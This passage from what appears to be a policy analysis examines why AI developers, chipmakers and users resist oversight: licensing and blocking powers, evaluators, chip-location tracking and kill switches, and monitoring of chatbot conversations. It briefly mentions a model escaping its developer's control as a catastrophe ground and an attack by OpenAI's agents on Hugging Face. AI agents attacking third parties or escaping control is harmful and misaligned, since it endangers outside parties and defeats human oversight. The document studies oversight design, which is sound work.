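| Power over release | Government can block dangerous models | Developer needs approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Government can block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent catastrophe |
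| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | Some would lapse |

Licensing is the most burdensome of these powers for a careful developer, because it applies to every release. Suppose a new model would earn Marram, the hypothetical developer, $2 million a day. If a regulator takes 30 days to approve it, the wait costs Marram $60 million. If Marram can release the model immediately but faces a 1% chance that the government will block it for 90 days, the expected loss is $1.8 million. Hashim and colleagues say that Schiff's licensing system would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law, so the leading companies may already bear some of this cost.

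A power to block models worries developers less if the law defines it narrowly. Anthropic's draft would let a government block a model only if the model threatened to cause more than $1 billion of damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would have to be imminent too, so a government that expected a model to help terrorists in a year's time might not be able to block it.

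Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. He thinks Anthropic's business interests prevailed over its concern for safety. Anthropic called the proposals sensible and said it had advocated them openly since June. It did agree to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, an October 2026 article in The Next Web.

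Anthropic, Musk and Altman all welcomed the idea of evaluators working inside a developer's offices, but the SAFE AI Act would make those evaluators government employees. Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer chooses the evaluators and can stop inviting them. It could not choose government evaluators or turn them away, and they might also pass what they learned to other parts of the government. Companies' reactions to this part of the bill should show whether they objected to close oversight or only to having no say over who carries it out.

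Liability was already contentious in Senate Bill 1047. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It seems intended to cover events like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which METR investigated. Developers can budget for an evaluator's fee, but not for the damage a future model might do to third parties.

The same bill would let officials limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research, and that no state law in force goes nearly that far. The sponsors promise due process and have asked for comments on the text. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the bill a floor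 that states can build on. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months.

Developers usually want federal law to override state law, but they resist the other powers. OpenAI's complaint about Massachusetts was partly that different rules in different states cause confusion. The complaint is reasonable, because a developer releases the same model everywhere. But a national rule can match the weakest state law as easily as the strongest. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft from September offered companies an override of state AI laws in exchange for a legal duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models.

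### Disagreement inside companies

Many employees can disagree with their company's official position. In 2024, while OpenAI, Google and Meta were opposing Senate Bill 1047, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including those three, signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it. Coxon resigned from Anthropic days before the company promised access for evaluators. Amodei presented that promise as his own decision, but some of the pressure for it came from people he had employed.

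The sharpest known conflict is at OpenAI, which announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

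The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers told METR and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A company has good reasons to control who shares its secrets, even with an evaluator it has invited in. But evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, as nursing-home inspectors depended on tips from staff. If employees think a badly worded message to an evaluator could get them fired, they will say less, whatever OpenAI intended, and the evaluator will learn less from the same formal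 access.

The law gives such employees limited help. Senate Bill 53 protects staff who report certain dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to act, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR. A developer and an evaluator could address this by agreeing in advance which employees may speak to the evaluator and what they may disclose.

Outside rules can also strengthen employees who want more safety work, like the mine safety managers who sought inspectors' help against head office. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed privacy chiefs at American companies for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). The chiefs said the threat of regulatory action, and laws that forced companies to announce data breaches, helped them win money and attention from senior managers.

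*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of the evidence on AI. It reviews 161 studies of people who work on the fairness, safety and transparency of AI products. Awareness of these problems has grown and the work has become more routine, but staff often still lack training and support from their organisations. Deng and colleagues advise policymakers to use the expectation of regulation, because it can lead companies to build up their teams before a law takes effect.

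Most of those studies rely on interviews, and only two of the 161 included a controlled experiment. Staff who want more resources may also overstate how much regulation helps. Few participants have probably worked on the catastrophic risks that the frontier laws address. Even so, a rule can benefit some people in a company and burden others. The same evaluation might give Marram's head of safety a budget and a seat in release meetings but delay the sales team by a month.

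### Weighing the explanations

The table compares the main episodes. It leaves out the bills in Congress because companies have had little time to respond to the latest versions.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law 2025) | EU code (2025) | Massachusetts proposal (2026) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent catastrophes | Produce evidence on catastrophic risks | Show how to comply with the AI Act | Find catastrophic risks early | Improve companies' own controls |
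| Scope | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits | Published plans, incident reports, risk summaries | Transparency, copyright, safety | Evaluation every 120 days, annual audit | Safety team, auditor, board review |
| Voice | Amendments after companies' letters | Expert panel, then amendments | Three drafts, over 1,000 participants | Lobbying of legislators | Companies agreed the terms |
| Secrecy | Published plans with secrets removed | Same, and incident reports stay confidential | Most documents go only to officials | Findings public | No dated promise to publish |
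| Who watches | Auditor and attorney general | State agencies | European Commission | Outside evaluators | Auditor the company hires |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost for a first violation | $1 million | 3% of turnover, under the Act | $3 million | None |
| Main cost | Lawsuits and safety duties | Paperwork | Documentation and limits on training data | Repeated testing and bad publicity | Auditor's fees |
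| Response | Anthropic and Musk mostly for; OpenAI, Google and Meta against | Anthropic for; two business groups against | Most signed; Meta refused; xAI signed one chapter | Anthropic for; OpenAI and Google against | All six companies signed |

The burden on developers fits the broad pattern well. Every company in the table joined the accord, which has no penalties, while the biggest developers united against Senate Bill 1047, which had large fines and legal duties. The European code also fits, even though many companies signed it despite the heavy fines. Those fines come from the AI Act and apply to companies that refuse the code as well, and signing made them easier to avoid.

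The evidence for the fairness explanation is weaker on whether companies had a voice. The European drafters consulted more widely than anyone else, and Meta still refused to sign. The evidence is stronger on whether the rules suited their purpose, an argument raised in Newsom's veto, Meta's refusal and xAI's objection to the copyright chapter, though all three could have used it as cover for something else. Nobody has asked the managers involved how fair they thought each process was, as researchers did with the directors of Australian nursing homes, so there is no measure of fairness to compare with the companies' behaviour.

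When companies split over the same bill, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did in Massachusetts, the bill's burden or fairness alone can't explain why. The companies themselves must differ, and one possibility is that the same rule costs some of them more than others.

Suppose three evaluations a year cost $6 million. Marram already pays outside evaluators $5 million a year for similar work, so the law would cost it only $1 million more. Its rival pays nothing and would have to spend the full $6 million, and its releases might slow down while it adjusted. If Marram expected to gain $2 million in profit from the rival's difficulties, it would be $1 million better off under the law. It would support the law even if its managers thought the danger of a catastrophe was zero. Large trucking fleets supported the electronic log for much the same reason.

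This explanation of why developers have welcomed some oversight and fought other oversight is doubtful. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have worked with METR too, so Anthropic may not have had much of a head start. Evaluators would also publish what they found about Anthropic's models, and the harm from one bad report could outweigh any advantage over a rival.

Different beliefs about risk are a more plausible cause. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was commercialising AI too fast. Anthropic was also friendlier than OpenAI to Senate Bill 1047, two years before the Massachusetts dispute, and a difference that lasts through several bills is unlikely to be just a matter of tactics. In the deterrence model, Anthropic may have a higher m, or willingness to comply.

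However, Anthropic also presents itself to customers and recruits as the careful AI company, so supporting strict laws is good marketing. Its consistent record could therefore reflect either a lasting belief or an effort to protect its brand. The two motives may also be impossible to separate inside the company, if people who fear AI choose to work there because of its reputation.

The October draft is hard to explain by belief in AI's dangers alone. A company that mainly feared catastrophe would probably ask for a broad power to stop dangerous models, but Anthropic asked for a narrow one. It may have thought that Congress would pass nothing stronger. It may also have worried that an administration could use a vague power against a company it disliked. That worry would be an objection to the monitor's legitimacy, and it is compatible with real fear of AI. Hashim's explanation, that Anthropic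 was protecting its business, needs fewer assumptions.

Rivalry may explain the timing of a company's position on oversight better than the position itself. If only one developer submits to testing, it risks falling behind its rivals, so it has a reason to want the same burden on everyone. Musk and Altman, who are bitter opponents, backed Amodei's plan within hours and said they were willing to meet him and the other developers. An agreement among competitors could make each more willing to accept evaluators, but it could also let them settle on the mildest evaluation the public would tolerate.

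Anthropic's positions are easier to reconcile if one distinguishes the power to examine models from the power to block them. The Massachusetts proposal would have let outsiders examine Anthropic's models three times a year and publish the results, but the state could not have used those results to halt the company's work. Anthropic's own draft would also have admitted evaluators, and it reserved the power to block a model for extreme cases. OpenAI and Google disagreed with Anthropic about how much examination was reasonable, but even Anthropic, the developer most favourable to evaluation, wanted tight limits on the power to stop a release.

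## Why do chipmakers and governments resist the tracking of compute?

A developer can welcome examination of its models and still resist a power to block them. Monitoring and control are harder to separate for chips, because a foreign company that learns its chips report their location to the US government may expect that government to be able to control the next generation remotely.

Chipmakers, cloud companies and foreign governments object that tracking compute creates security holes, invades privacy, may not work, reduces sales and will eventually be used for other purposes. Each objection has some truth in it, but is also useful to someone with another reason to avoid being watched.

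### What each kind of tracking reveals

| Kind of tracking | What it reveals | Who learns it | Who tends to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | That a developer is training a big model, how much computing it uses and how the developer protects it | The government | Developers |
| Checks on cloud customers | Who rents the chips, who owns that company and how much it uses | The cloud provider, then the government | Cloud providers and their foreign customers |
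| Checks on where chips are | The country or building a chip is in, and sometimes who has it | The chipmaker or exporter, then the government | Chipmakers, foreign data centres and their governments |

Suppose Marram, the hypothetical developer, trains its next model on 20,000 rented chips in Malaysia. The government would learn from a report on the training run that the model is in development. A customer check would identify Marram and its owners, and a location check would show that the chips are still in Malaysia. None of these measures would show what the chips are calculating. Checking that would require separate methods of confidential verification.

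The information is still commercially sensitive. If each of the 20,000 chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 8 × 10^18 a second and need about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations. A rival who learned the start date and the number of chips could estimate when Marram would be ready to launch.

A location check also doesn't identify customers, so a chip in an approved Malaysian data centre passes even if a Chinese company is renting it. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that US lawmakers worry about both middlemen in Southeast Asia and remote access, so they have pursued checks on both location and customers.

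### From training runs to cloud customers

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the federal government their training runs above 10^26 operations, their measures to protect the models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the location and power of those clusters. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry for national defence.

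The Commerce Department proposed two rules in 2024 to carry out the order. One would have made the reports quarterly. The other would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

Critics of the reporting requirement said Congress had never meant a law about defence supplies to cover routine paperwork from software developers. They questioned the department's authority more than the burden, which fell on only a few companies. The objection had some merit, though the department had long used the same law to survey other industries. Cloud companies argued that identity checks would be expensive and that foreign customers might switch to providers outside the United States. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before either rule was final, which ended the federal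 duty to report training runs.

The AI Diffusion Rule, a broader scheme that the Biden administration issued in its last days, would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026.

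The regulation that rescinded it also brought back checks on cloud customers, in a form aimed at China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the checks are meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip exports by renting the chips in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

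The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. An operator has to find out who ultimately owns its customers and add up what they use across linked data centres to stay within the rule. The rule also applies if the use changes after export, so the operator has to keep checking.

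The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the government published it. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, but this is a weak form of voice because they can influence revisions and not the original decision.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Two data centres in Malaysia can therefore be treated differently depending on whether their parent company is American. That may be sensible, since US courts have more power over American companies, but a Malaysian owner will see it as inconsistent.

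Martin (2026) spoke to Richard Rudometkin, head of sales at an Illinois computer company with a base in Malaysia, for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Rudometkin thinks extra safeguards are good for weeding out "the bad players". But he said that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced an entirely new layer of compliance, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". He objected to both delay and insult, so the cost-based and fairness explanations both apply to him.

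### The Chip Security Act

The longest dispute has been over tracking the location of chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster followed with a House version. Any one of the bill's mechanisms for verifying location would satisfy it, so the Commerce Department could accept site audits or signed statements and never require location signals.

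The bill has since become less strict. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original with the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026.

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a basic mechanism | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Companies must report failed checks and signs of tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
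| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms that it judges appropriate | Must do so | May do so, within 2 years of the assessment |

If Congress passed the committee's deadlines in December 2026, exported chips might not need a basic mechanism until December 2027 or a stronger one until about December 2030. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal background, assumes that industry pressure caused the delays, which is plausible, but the text alone can't show it. Longer deadlines also address a fair complaint that engineers need time for testing. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits don't have to be unannounced.

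The bill's chances of being added to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, improved quickly after mid-November. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said on 30 November that the defence bill should include restrictions to keep advanced technology from China, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted.

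A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. A former White House official they quote says the bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips, which would give the November rule firmer legal support.

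The chip measures gained momentum from reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation over smuggled chips. Officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Megaspeed says the reports about its business lack verifiable evidence. The scandal made it harder for Nvidia to oppose tracking, though it didn't make tracking easier or cheaper.

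### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which opposed the bill in March 2026, called chip tracking "potentially infeasible" and described the mandates as "new" and "untested". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster, as a cosponsor, has an interest in making the bill seem practical.

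Both statements could be honest. An association speaks for many companies, and a small chip designer may struggle with what Nvidia's engineers find easy. "We can do this" might also mean that a chip can report its location, while "infeasible" might mean that nobody can make the report reliable enough to catch a determined smuggler.

The objection applies to only one of the bill's options. NVIDIA already uses site audits, visiting customers after delivery to check that its products are where they should be. But audits are slow and expensive. Bot Mutiny cites a September finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, that location signals would be the most cost-effective choice.

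The committee text also gives companies a reason to understate what they can do. It would require mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. These limits protect companies from having to do the impossible, but they also mean that the more Congress and Commerce believe location signals don't work yet, the less Commerce can demand.

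Nvidia itself has since weakened the argument. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional monitoring program that is free and open-source. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must use the program. Nvidia now describes it as a tool for verifying the identity and location of chips for BIS audits, and says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

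The description "untested" is therefore out of date. But the tests mostly involved customers who had chosen to install the program, which smugglers would not do.

Even an accurate check can raise many false alarms when it covers millions of chips. Suppose exporters track two million chips, 1,000 of which have been smuggled. Each month the check catches 90% of the smuggled chips but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 legitimate chips, perhaps because of a faulty network. It would flag 900 smuggled chips and about 2,000 legitimate ones, so about two out of three alarms would be false.

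If Commerce acted only after three failures in a row, and failures were independent, it would almost never flag a chip that hadn't been smuggled, but would still flag 729 of the 1,000 smuggled ones. In practice, a faulty network might make the same chips fail every month, so some owners would need a chance to explain. The committee text gives companies reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before they have to report it, which serves the same purpose as an appeal.

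### Back doors and remote shut-off

Nvidia's best-known argument is that attackers could exploit back doors and "kill switches" built into chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, made this argument in a company blog post in August 2025. A back door is a hidden way into a device, and a kill switch lets someone disable it from a distance. For either to work, the chip must obey anyone who has the right secret. A thief who stole the secret, or a hacker who found a flaw in the design, could disable hospitals, banks and laboratories that used the same chip. A company can correct faulty software with an update, but may have to replace faulty hardware.

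Reber pointed to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design for encrypted phones that let officials obtain the keys. Researchers found a weakness in it, buyers stayed away, and the government abandoned it. He distinguished built-in controls from software that the owner chooses to install and can control, such as a program for finding a lost phone.

The back-door argument is strong against remote shut-off but much weaker against location signals. A chip that answers a server by signing a message with its own key doesn't have to obey any instructions, so a thief who stole the key might fake the chip's location but couldn't turn the chip off. New code can still contain mistakes, and the Act would order officials to look for them. But talk of back doors makes a location check sound as dangerous as remote shut-off, which helps companies that oppose both.

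Under the committee text, Commerce must assess "enhanced" mechanisms and may require the ones it finds appropriate. The text itself doesn't prescribe a remote shut-off, but chipmakers can't be sure what officials will consider appropriate in four years. They therefore worry about control partly because the requirements could expand.

Nvidia also had an urgent reason to reassure customers. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company on 31 July 2025, five days before Reber's post, to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American legislators' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating and shutting down its chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

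The Chinese regulator published no evidence for its suspicion. The Chinese government also wants companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare helps Huawei and other domestic suppliers. But the suspicion had some basis. American politicians were proposing to make exported chips report their location, and Reuters reported that August that US officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers.

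### Theft prevention or foreign control

A US legislator sees tracking as a way to check that a chip's buyer keeps to the terms of sale. The United States sells the chip on condition that it doesn't reach certain buyers, and in this view an honest customer loses nothing by proving that it hasn't. Tim Scott took this view when he opened the December hearing. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records him asking whether American companies could be trusted with the country's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

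A buyer in Malaysia or Brazil has paid for the chip and considers it their own property, but the tracker stays on for the life of the chip and reports to a foreign government. If the US Commerce Department kept the record of locations and users that the bill would allow, the US government would know how much advanced computing each country had, where it was and who ran it. American officials could use that information to decide which companies to pressure in a trade dispute, or to identify targets in a war.

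American legislators share this fear when the products come from China. The defence bill that would require businesses to track chips abroad would also ban Chinese vehicles from the United States until at least 2042. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, an earlier regulation already shut out most Chinese carmakers, citing the risk that sensitive data about drivers would reach China. Carmakers such as General Motors and Toyota have lobbied for the ban, so a security concern can protect domestic companies from competition in the United States too.

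A car full of cameras collects far more than a chip that answers a signal, but both buyers have to trust a seller whose government can force it to cooperate. Explaining the program clearly wouldn't remove that problem, because Nvidia would still have to obey American law even if a Chinese official had read every line of the software.

### Smuggled chips and lost sales

Nvidia used to play down smuggling. When MIT Technology Review asked in October whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent it, the company didn't answer directly. It sent a statement saying that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion", which it called a drop in the bucket compared with the computing China already had.

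On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says he had never acknowledged this before. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

The two statements don't strictly conflict, because smuggling can happen in insignificant amounts. But the less smuggling there is, the fewer sales Nvidia would lose by helping to stop it. A company that argues both that smuggling is trivial and that tracking would be ruinous must believe that tracking would drive away honest customers.

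Some chipmakers might resist tracking partly because it would end sales that supply smugglers. Suppose a chipmaker sells $2 billion of chips abroad each year to front companies that pass them to smugglers. Tracking would end those sales and also drive away honest buyers who spend $1 billion a year. The chipmaker could truthfully tell Congress that the rule would cost it $3 billion in annual sales. But the rule is meant to stop the $2 billion in sales to front companies, so only the loss of the other $1 billion is a reason to reconsider it. Outsiders can't easily separate the two figures, because a front company looks like an ordinary customer until its chips disappear.

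Customers who leave over tracking may buy from China instead. The United States would then lose the sale and know even less about the buyer's computing. This is the strongest form of the argument about sales, but it depends on whether buyers have a comparable alternative. Those who don't will order the chips even if they object to tracking, much as people who distrusted social media platforms kept using them.

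Not knowing where chips go can also protect a seller, because many export controls, including the November rule on data centres, depend on what the seller knows. Huang planned to tell the senators that Nvidia had not knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). American law counts deliberate avoidance of the facts as a form of knowledge, but a chip that has failed its location check for three months is much harder to overlook than a rumour about a customer. In the deterrence model, tracking raises the chance of detection for careless sellers as well as smugglers.

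Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds came three days before Huang's public testimony. The company also said it would apply the new remote-access rules worldwide and supported legislation to give them a firmer legal basis. This fits the cost-based explanation well, because the technology had existed for about a year but appearing uncooperative had become more damaging. It also helped that most of the burden falls on foreign cloud companies, which must let Nvidia monitor them if they want its chips.

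### Why buyers expect the purpose to widen

The short history of chip tracking gives buyers little reason to think it will be used for only one purpose. In May 2026 Nvidia was still promoting Fleet Intelligence as a way for companies to view their chips around the world, monitor their health and confirm that nobody had tampered with them. Six months later, in a change Nvidia announced openly, some customers had to use it to do business, and its data served as evidence for US government audits.

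Foster wants to go further. He said in November that he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced chips, and that a chip would need a valid licence before it could connect. Because the US government could refuse a licence or let it expire, the requirement would work like a remote shut-off. Foster may have good reasons, since the technique would make smuggled chips useless as well as visible. But his plan also confirms the fear of Nvidia's customers that officials would first ask where a chip was and then ask for the power to decide whether it ran.

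Supporters of international AI agreements want to use chip tracking for more than export control. Rehman wants to require the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, partly because the records could help verify a future treaty. That might be a better reason to collect them than export control, but a buyer who accepted a check against smuggling would not have agreed to this different use. American truckers had a similar experience when their employers added their own tracking to the devices that recorded drivers' hours for safety.

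The fear of a wider purpose can cost more sales than the location check. A foreign buyer will choose tracked American chips when

g ≥ r + sD

Here g is the monetary value of the American chips' advantage over the alternative, r is what the buyer would pay to keep the chips' location private, s is the chance that the US government will one day cut the buyer off, and D is the damage if it does.

Suppose the American chips are worth an extra $50 million to a Brazilian cloud company, privacy is worth $2 million to it, and losing its chips would cost $1 billion. If it sees a 1% chance of a cut-off, the expected cost of choosing American chips is $12 million, so it buys them. If talk of operating licences raises that chance to 6%, the expected cost rises to $62 million and it buys elsewhere, even though it would reveal no more about its location than before.

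Industry can also exploit this fear. Almost any useful record could later be used for another purpose, so a lobbyist who treats that possibility as decisive can object to every form of monitoring. The objection is more convincing when someone with power has already proposed such a use, as Foster has.

### What a better design could change

| Objection | Changes that would help | What would remain |
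|---|---|---|
| Security | A location reply that cannot carry commands, open code, outside testing before launch | New code can always contain mistakes |
| Privacy | Report only whether a chip is in an approved area, and let an independent body hold the details | Buyers must trust that body |
| Feasibility | Trials before deadlines, audits as a fallback, repeat checks before any penalty | Some smugglers would escape notice |
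| Lost sales | The same rule for every seller, and faster licences for buyers who accept tracking | Smugglers' orders, and buyers who want no American supplier |
| Wider purposes | Limits written into law, an expiry date, no technical means of shut-off | A later Congress can change the law |

Export control often requires only a chip's rough location, so privacy is easier to protect than the dispute suggests. Mainland China is more than 1,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China. The government doesn't need to know which building the chip is in. The same server could check many of Malaysia's data centres, which are just across the water from Singapore. A data centre in northern Vietnam would need a finer check, since even a one-millisecond limit, which allows a distance of up to 150 kilometres, might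 include places across the border.

Commerce could also be told only about chips whose location can't be confirmed. The committee text would already require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. An independent body could run the checks and pass on only the failures, just as the gatekeeper keeps pilots' names from their managers. The optional register of every chip and user would undo this protection, so Congress would have to decide whether enforcement needs the register.

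Tracking is a burden, but buyers might want it if it got them licences faster. Rudometkin told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval. The government could offer faster approval in return for tracking in Malaysia and the four other countries that now need licences, and this would require no new technology. The offer might appeal most to the honest customers who have most reason to resent the delay.

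It is harder to convince buyers that limits on future use will last. Congress could forbid Commerce to use location data for anything except stopping smuggling, and make the programme expire after five years. Courts could enforce those limits against officials, but Congress could repeal them. Building chips without shutdown hardware would reassure buyers more, because no new law could add that hardware to chips they already own. It would also rule out the operating licences that Foster wants. Supporters of tracking may have to choose between being able to disable smuggled chips and having the trust of honest buyers.

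China objects to the purpose of chip tracking. The United States tracks chips to keep the most advanced ones out of Chinese hands, and the Chinese government will not approve of that however accurate, private or courteous the tracking becomes. Fair procedure has less effect on people who already hold a firm view of the right result, as a state does when it thinks export controls are meant to hold it back. The chemical weapons treaty avoided this problem because its members gave up the same weapons and opened their own factories to inspection. Chip tracking is one-sided, since American data centres do not report their location to the Chinese government. If both countries declared their largest data centres to each other, or to an international agency, the arrangement might look less like foreign control, but its purpose would be to limit what both countries built, not to stop one of them from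 buying chips.

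## What will users and customers accept when AI companies monitor how models are used?

A company that runs an AI model can see what people do with it, which a chip's location tracker can't show. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so monitoring deployed models covers far more people than any other form of AI oversight.

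Users and customers have almost no say in the rules, but they can leave a provider more easily than a developer can leave California. A large customer can also negotiate the terms or punish a supplier for insisting on them.

### What companies collect and who sees it

| Form of monitoring | What it collects | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scanning | Conversations and patterns of behaviour | Software, unless it flags something |
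| Human review | The flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's past behaviour | Trained reviewers |
| Retention | Stored conversations | The company, and anyone with a valid legal order |
| Aggregate analysis | Summaries of many conversations, grouped by subject | Staff, who see groups and not individuals |
| Identity checks | A government identity document | The company or its contractor |
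| Police referral | Whatever the company passes on about a user | Police, and perhaps a court |

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company uses classifiers and other software to look for signs of harmful activity. A reviewer then reads each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police, even if the user hasn't named a target, a method or a time.

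Reviewers work in secure systems with limited access, and users can appeal against a ban. The policy does not state how long OpenAI keeps flagged conversations. The policy is mainly about violence, but the scanning also enforces rules against harassment, illicit activity and attempts to bypass safeguards. Someone who accepts scanning to prevent a massacre may not accept it for all of these purposes.

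Aggregate analysis is meant to show how people use a model without exposing any of them. In 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which a model summarises conversations, leaves out identifying details and groups similar ones together. Staff see a group only if it contains enough different users. They might learn that many people ask for help with tax forms, but not who those people are. This helps a company spot trends, but to stop a particular attacker it has to look at individuals.

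Governments also ask for users' data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for the content of conversations in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. Requests for other information rose from 224 to 620. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 earlier content requests.

### Deleted chats and identity documents

Stored conversations can be used for purposes that neither the user nor the company chose. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times was suing the company over copyright, and the logs might show users getting the newspaper's articles from the chatbot. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them. Millions of people with no connection to the case lost that protection until September, when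 OpenAI no longer had to keep new conversations.

OpenAI objected that the order invaded its users' privacy, but it also had its own interest at stake, since the logs could help its opponent. The order did not cover customers on OpenAI's plan for large organisations, or those whose contracts already prevented it from storing their data. Contracts that prevented storage protected customers better than a promise to delete, because a court can't order a company to keep data it never stored.

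Without identity checks, a user who loses an account can usually open another in a few minutes, so the penalty F in the deterrence model is close to zero, however good the scanning is. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check for developers who wanted to use certain advanced models through its programming interface. Someone at the organisation had to show a government identity document from a supported country, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This would make it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name.

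Honest developers have to show an identity document only once, but they must trust whoever stores it. The check also links their real names to everything they later do with the model. A company can more easily defend the check as suited to its purpose if it requires identification only for its riskiest features, because a student who wants essay help can then stay anonymous.

### Blamed for watching and for not acting

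In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it might report some users to the police. Gizmodo described the policy as covering threats to other people, while ChatGPT would encourage users who talked about hurting themselves to seek help. Many people were angry. Futurism asked how OpenAI would know where a user was, and how it would stop someone from impersonating an enemy and typing threats to get that person's home raided. Readers worried that armed police would make a mental-health crisis worse.

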